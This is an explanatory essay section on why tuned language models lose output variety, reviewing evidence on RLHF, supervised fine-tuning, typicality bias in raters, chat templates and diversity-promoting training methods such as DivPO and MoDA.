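People often blame RLHF for the loss of variety, partly because of *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a blog post from the AI safety company Conjecture. It compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model tuned to follow instructions, with davinci, an older base model. When asked "Are bugs real?", the tuned model nearly always replied that there is no one answer to this question, and it often gave its chosen tokens probabilities above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci's choices were spread fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely. Raising the temperature to 1.4 barely changed the answer about bugs, and at 1.9 the text soon became nonsense.

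The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF", but its author later learned that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF and added a correction. The mistake is instructive because the author's reasoning was close to the simple divergence account. The model's confidence seemed to the author to be at odds with supervised training, which rewards a model for being as uncertain as the data warrant, whereas reinforcement learning was known to reduce entropy.

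According to replies to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI trained the model discussed there with a method it called FeedME. This was supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The best-known early example of mode collapse attributed to RLHF therefore came from supervised fine-tuning.

This example is confounded, however. According to one reply, OpenAI's Jan Leike said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, SFT may only have copied their output patterns, as it may have done with Think's teachers.

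A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated the random-number test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that the preference for 97 was gone. Across four prompts, the base models did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned ones. The post suggests that the KL penalty in RLHF, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, may protect entropy.

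This evidence is thin because it covers only a handful of prompts and the spread over a single number. One commenter who had written poetry with both models found text-davinci-003 much more repetitive, and argued that entropy measured one token at a time would miss this. The two models also differed in more than one stage of training, so neither post can isolate the effect of a single stage.

### How much convergence the base model already has

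Fortier and colleagues argue that SFT mostly reveals preferences that the base model learned in pretraining. To test this, they tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and added 30 metaphors that taught it the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 used the five topics in the test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images that the model later favoured for them. The tuned model still favoured certain images, such as the river for time and the shadow for doubt. On average, the most common image made up 39% of its answers on a topic.

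They then added one metaphor for each topic, using the same prompt as in the test. When the metaphor used the model's most common image, that image's average share rose from 39% to 69%. When it used the sixth most common image instead, that image's share was between 1% and 12%. The last set of metaphors used food, with time as a sandwich and nostalgia as a cupcake. None of these images became common in the model's output, even when the researchers updated all of the model's weights instead of just a small set of added ones.

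The training data contained one answer to "Write a metaphor about time", the sandwich metaphor, so the model could reach the lowest possible loss on that prompt only by giving that answer every time. After 14 passes through the data, it still favored the river metaphor. The model was therefore far from the optimum of its forward-KL objective, and its output depended largely on its starting point.

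Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up contradicts the claim that SFT can't introduce it, because the model learned to use the sandwich metaphor from five to seven copies, and seven copies are less than 1% of the training set. A commercial SFT set with millions of examples from a few teachers could easily repeat a phrase that one teacher uses often that many times. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments changed single examples and not the overall mix, so the results don't conflict with the evidence that broad data can restore variety.

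In a test for convergence without any tuning, three base models completed the start of a metaphor. After a plain introduction, their metaphors for time were varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When the text began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as an assistant's reply might, 87% of Llama's metaphors for time used a river, while 85% of Olmo 3's and 76% of Qwen3's used a thief. For other topics, the most common image made up between 16% and 56% of answers.

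Base models can therefore produce narrow answers before any preference tuning, but how narrow depends on the kind of answer the prompt suggests. In another test, the researchers put three example metaphors before the one about time and varied how conventional the examples were.

| Example metaphors | River | Thief | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| Less conventional | 27% | 2% | 71% |
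| Mixed | 64% | 15% | 21% |

After less conventional examples, the "other" answers included 26 different images. So the base model has both a narrow and a varied way of writing metaphors, and the surrounding text determines which one it uses. On this reading, one effect of SFT is to make the narrow way the default. This reduces variety for a user who asks a plain question without requiring the model to forget the alternatives, and it can happen without a reward or a mode-seeking divergence.

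Tuning sometimes changes a model's favourite image. The Llama base model's most common image for nostalgia was a time machine, and after SFT it was a photograph. Olmo 3's base model favoured a thief as the image for time, but the sample responses that Fortier and colleagues print from its tuned versions all use a river. Pretraining may explain why a tuned model has a favourite at all, but in these cases later training influenced which image it was.

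## Preference for familiar answers, and the effect of chat formats

Preference tuning can make a model more likely to use the image it already uses most, simply because raters like familiar writing. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this preference "typicality bias" and argue that it is a basic cause of lost variety. They draw on psychology findings that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to read. Because the bias is in the preference data, it would make a model's output less varied even if the reward model learned those data perfectly.

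### From a taste for the familiar to a sharper target

Suppose that the reward for a response y is

r(y) = u(y) + κ log π_ref(y),

where u(y) is how useful the response really is and κ is the strength of the bias. The log-probability stands in for familiarity, because a model trained on a huge body of text gives high probability to the kind of text it has often seen. Dividing the reward by β and exponentiating turns the second term into π_ref(y)^(κ/β), so the RLHF target becomes proportional to

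π_ref(y)^(1 + κ/β) × exp(u(y)/β).

Among equally useful answers, the target is therefore the reference model's distribution raised to a power above 1 and rescaled. If κ is twice β, the power is 3. A 60–40 split between two answers then becomes about 77–23, and a 90–10 split becomes about 99.9–0.1. Sampling whole responses at a temperature of one third would have the same effect. MARA's correction amounts to setting κ to −β, which makes the power 0 and all good answers equally likely.

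Raising probabilities to a power above 1 never changes their order, so typicality bias can make the most likely answer more likely, but it can't explain why Olmo 3's most common answer changed from a thief to a river. It also can't explain narrowing in RLVR, because a program that checks answers doesn't score familiar ones higher.

### How strong the bias is

To estimate κ, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses to the same prompt, and tested whether the response with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When two responses differed in familiarity by one standard deviation, the more familiar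 one had the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time.

Part of this preference may reflect real quality. A clear, well-organised response is likely to be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one, even if the two are equally correct. In a second check, five base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs across four preference datasets. This check does not separate probability from quality either. It also did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets.

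The estimate also can't be put directly into the formula, because it uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole response. For a response of L tokens, the power is therefore 1 + κ/(βL). With κ = 0.57, β = 0.1 and 200 tokens, the power is only 1.03, and β would have to fall to about 0.0014 for it to reach 3. For a one-token answer the power would be 6.7, but an estimate from full chatbot responses may not hold for answers that short.

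The measured bias can still have a large effect on style. A difference of one standard deviation in familiarity gives a reward gap of 0.35, which multiplies the familiar response's odds by 33 at β = 0.1 and by about 1,100 at β = 0.05. Stock phrasing throughout a response could produce a difference of that size. A 60–40 preference for one idea over another could not produce it, because such a preference adds only 0.4 to the total log-probability, or 0.002 per token over 200 tokens. The HelpSteer result is therefore better evidence that raters push models towards familiar wording than it is that raters push models towards common ideas.

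The formula also assumes that the reward keeps rising with probability. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which generated text was of lower quality when it was very likely or very unlikely, so the bias probably weakens or reverses for very predictable text. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. If that holds generally, using a tuned model as the judge instead of its base model should add little to the bias.

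### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The remedy in *Verbalized Sampling* changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. *Verbalized Sampling* compares this with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a list of five without probabilities, taking 30 responses per prompt for each method. The table gives averages across models. Diversity is embedding distance as a percentage, and a judge model scored quality.

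| Task and score | One answer | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems, quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories, diversity | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories, quality | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes, diversity | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, quality | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

Most of the gain comes from asking for a list, and the probabilities add less. The probabilities mattered more in human ratings of stories, where average diversity on a four-point scale was 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities had little benefit over a plain request for all possible answers. On a set of simple questions, a hundred answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87% with probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter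 Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%.

The extra variety was useful in training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each kind of prompt, added solutions from another model, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each set. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 27.2% before this training. It fell to 26.1% after training on questions requested one at a time, but rose to 30.5% with lists and 32.7% with probabilities.

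### Erased, or only less likely?

Tuning cannot have erased variety that a different prompt brings back. With ordinary requests, the diversity score of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 fell from 22.5 in the base model to 5.3 after DPO. With requests for probabilities, it stayed around 15 after each stage of tuning, about two-thirds of the base model's level. This is consistent with the theory, because each prompt has its own target distribution. For example, a model can keep giving the same joke when asked for one and still produce different jokes when asked for five.

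A prompt can make a model's answers more varied without recovering the base model's distribution. When asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet said California 95 times and named only one other state. The new prompt asked for 20 answers per call, and five calls produced 100 answers that included California five times and covered 20 states. If no list repeated a state, all five lists must have contained the same 20 states.

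Zhang and colleagues' own argument implies something similar. They suppose that a fully collapsed model gives one fixed output per prompt. If that output is a list of answers with probabilities, drawing from the list can still give varied answers. Their proof that such a list could reproduce the base model's distribution assumes that the stated probabilities are accurate. They were fairly accurate in one small test, which asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet to list every US state with its probability. The KL divergences of the models' probabilities from the states' frequencies in a large web corpus were 0.14 and 0.15, compared with 0.44 for equal probabilities.

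A list also keeps the model's earlier answers in its context, so it can avoid repeating them, as West and Potts's tuned models did when they wrote ten numbers in a row. There is less evidence that the method uncovers hidden correct answers. On factual questions, at least one of five answers was right 43% of the time with single requests and 45% when the prompt asked for probabilities. No one has tested whether a prompt could bring back the rare solutions that some models lose during RLVR.

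### Chat templates

Chatbot software usually wraps a request in a template, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template affects the variety of responses. They gave five tuned models the same requests with the full template and as a bare instruction. On six tasks, they sampled ten responses to each of 512 prompts and measured embedding distance. On three more, they collected 1,024 responses and measured the entropy of the news topics, travel destinations or book titles.

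The bare instruction gave more variety in 41 of the 45 comparisons. The table shows embedding distances for one of the story-completion tasks.

| Model | Full template | Bare instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT only | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The Tulu model had been through SFT but no preference tuning, so the effect does not require training on a reward. It also does not depend much on the exact markers, since replacing them with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", restored only part of the variety. Raising the temperature increased diversity less with the template than without it. On the same story task, asking a small Llama model for diversity inside the template raised its distance from 0.20 to 0.23, while removing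 the template raised it to 0.38.

Because the weights were identical in both conditions, the template must trigger a narrower behaviour that the model already has. This fits Fortier and colleagues' finding that an assistant-like opening narrows even a base model's metaphors. How the model acquired the behaviour is unclear from this result. Developers do preference tuning with the template in place, so the tuning could have taught the model a narrow style that a bare instruction only partly triggers.

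When a reward model picked the best of up to 32 responses to general requests, answers written without the template won less often at every sample size. To see whether training could avoid this trade-off, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with and without the template.

| Training format | Format in use | GSM8K accuracy | Diversity, long story prompts | Diversity, short stories |
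|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 39.4% | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Template | Bare | 23.9% | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Bare | Bare | 43.6% | 0.53 | 0.40 |

Training without the template kept the accuracy and most of the extra variety on long story prompts, but less than a third of the extra variety on short stories. For short stories, much of the benefit of a bare instruction seems to come from its mismatch with the training format, which moves the model out of its tuned behaviour altogether. Dropping the markers from the whole pipeline would therefore solve only part of the problem.

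### Rewarding rare answers

Two training methods directly counter the preference for common answers. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), from Lanchantin and colleagues, samples a pool of responses to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. Responses near the top of the score range count as good and those near the bottom as bad. DivPO then pairs the rarest good response with the most common bad one and trains on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss. Rarity can be measured by a response's probability under the model, by how unusual its words are, or by a judge model. A parameter ρ sets how far from the top or bottom a score can be for the response to still count as good or bad, so a larger ρ allows more variety but lower quality.

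"Diverse Preference Optimization" first tests DivPO by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent random people, the task on which the model so often chose the name Astrid. Across names, cities and occupations, distinct values made up 24% of the original model's valid answers. That share fell to 9% after DPO on freshly generated responses and rose to 54% after DivPO on the same kind of data. Models trained with either method produced valid output more than 99% of the time. But the task had only one prompt, so the result shows that training can flatten a single distribution, which is easier than making a model varied in general.

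The trade-off was clearer on stories with new titles. The trained models proposed keywords, and the original Llama model used them to write 16 stories per title.

| Source of keywords | Distinct words per title | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

At ρ = 30%, the stories used 15% more distinct words than with DPO, and their score was about 2% lower.

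*Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) makes variety optional by training one model to answer differently in each of six roles. A line in the prompt, such as "You are role 1", sets the role, and a user who wants one answer leaves it out. Each response earns a quality reward. If its quality score passes a threshold based on five answers from the original model, it also earns a bonus for its embedding distance from the closest of the other five responses. Without the threshold, the model could earn the bonus with irrelevant text. Penalties discourage excessive length and switching languages.

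Korbak and colleagues had pointed out that rewarding each response separately cannot encourage variety across a set of responses. Because this bonus depends on the other roles' answers, it can reward that variety. The dependence also makes the target change during training, so the usual formula for p no longer describes a fixed target.

The method, MoDA, produced 40 different shades in 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. The table gives averages over four sets of creative and scientific tasks, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Ability is the average accuracy on seven general benchmarks.

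| Model | Embedding distance | Learned diversity score | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.427 | 62.9% |
| DivPO | 0.271 | 0.453 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 0.482 | 73.2% |

The gain in embedding distance probably overstates the gain in the diversity of ideas, because MoDA trains on a similar measure. A separate classifier, which predicts whether two responses differ in meaning, found a much smaller improvement. Most of the rise in ability came from two multiple-choice tests, where the higher scores may reflect better-formatted answers more than new knowledge. With reasoning turned on, the average score rose only from 75.8% to 76.8%.

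MoDA's quality on the creative tasks was mixed. On NoveltyBench, a test of varied answers, its quality score rose from 4.58 to 5.47 without reasoning but fell from 4.90 to 3.39 with it. On a task that asks for future research papers, MoDA barely increased variety. Training did matter, since in an ablation MoDA's embedding distance was 77% higher than that of the original model with the same role prompts. Training on quality alone made responses less varied than the role prompts did, and training on diversity alone ruined accuracy.

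### How the causes combine at a small β

In a hypothetical example, "river" and "thief" are equally useful one-word metaphors for time. The base model prefers "river" by 60 to 40, and SFT or the chat format raises this to 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. If raters have a typicality bias of κ = 0.1, the target odds are as follows.

| β | Power | Starting from 1.5 to 1 | Starting from 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
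| 1 | 1.1 | 1.6 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.3 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 86 to 1 | 4.2 million to 1 |

The bias raises the reference model's odds to a power, so it has a larger effect when the model's distribution is already narrow. A small β would also magnify any real difference in usefulness between answers.

These odds are all properties of the target distribution, so a model that can represent it would reproduce them whether it minimized forward or reverse KL. Diversity narrows during SFT under a forward-KL loss, and adding or removing the chat template changes diversity without any training. DivPO and MoDA also made responses more varied without introducing a new divergence, since DivPO keeps DPO's loss and MoDA keeps a reverse-KL penalty.

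However, a mode-seeking fit is more likely to lose the rarer answer when the target is narrower, because the penalty for leaving out "thief" falls from 0.51β at odds of 60 to 40 to 0.016β at 64 to 1.
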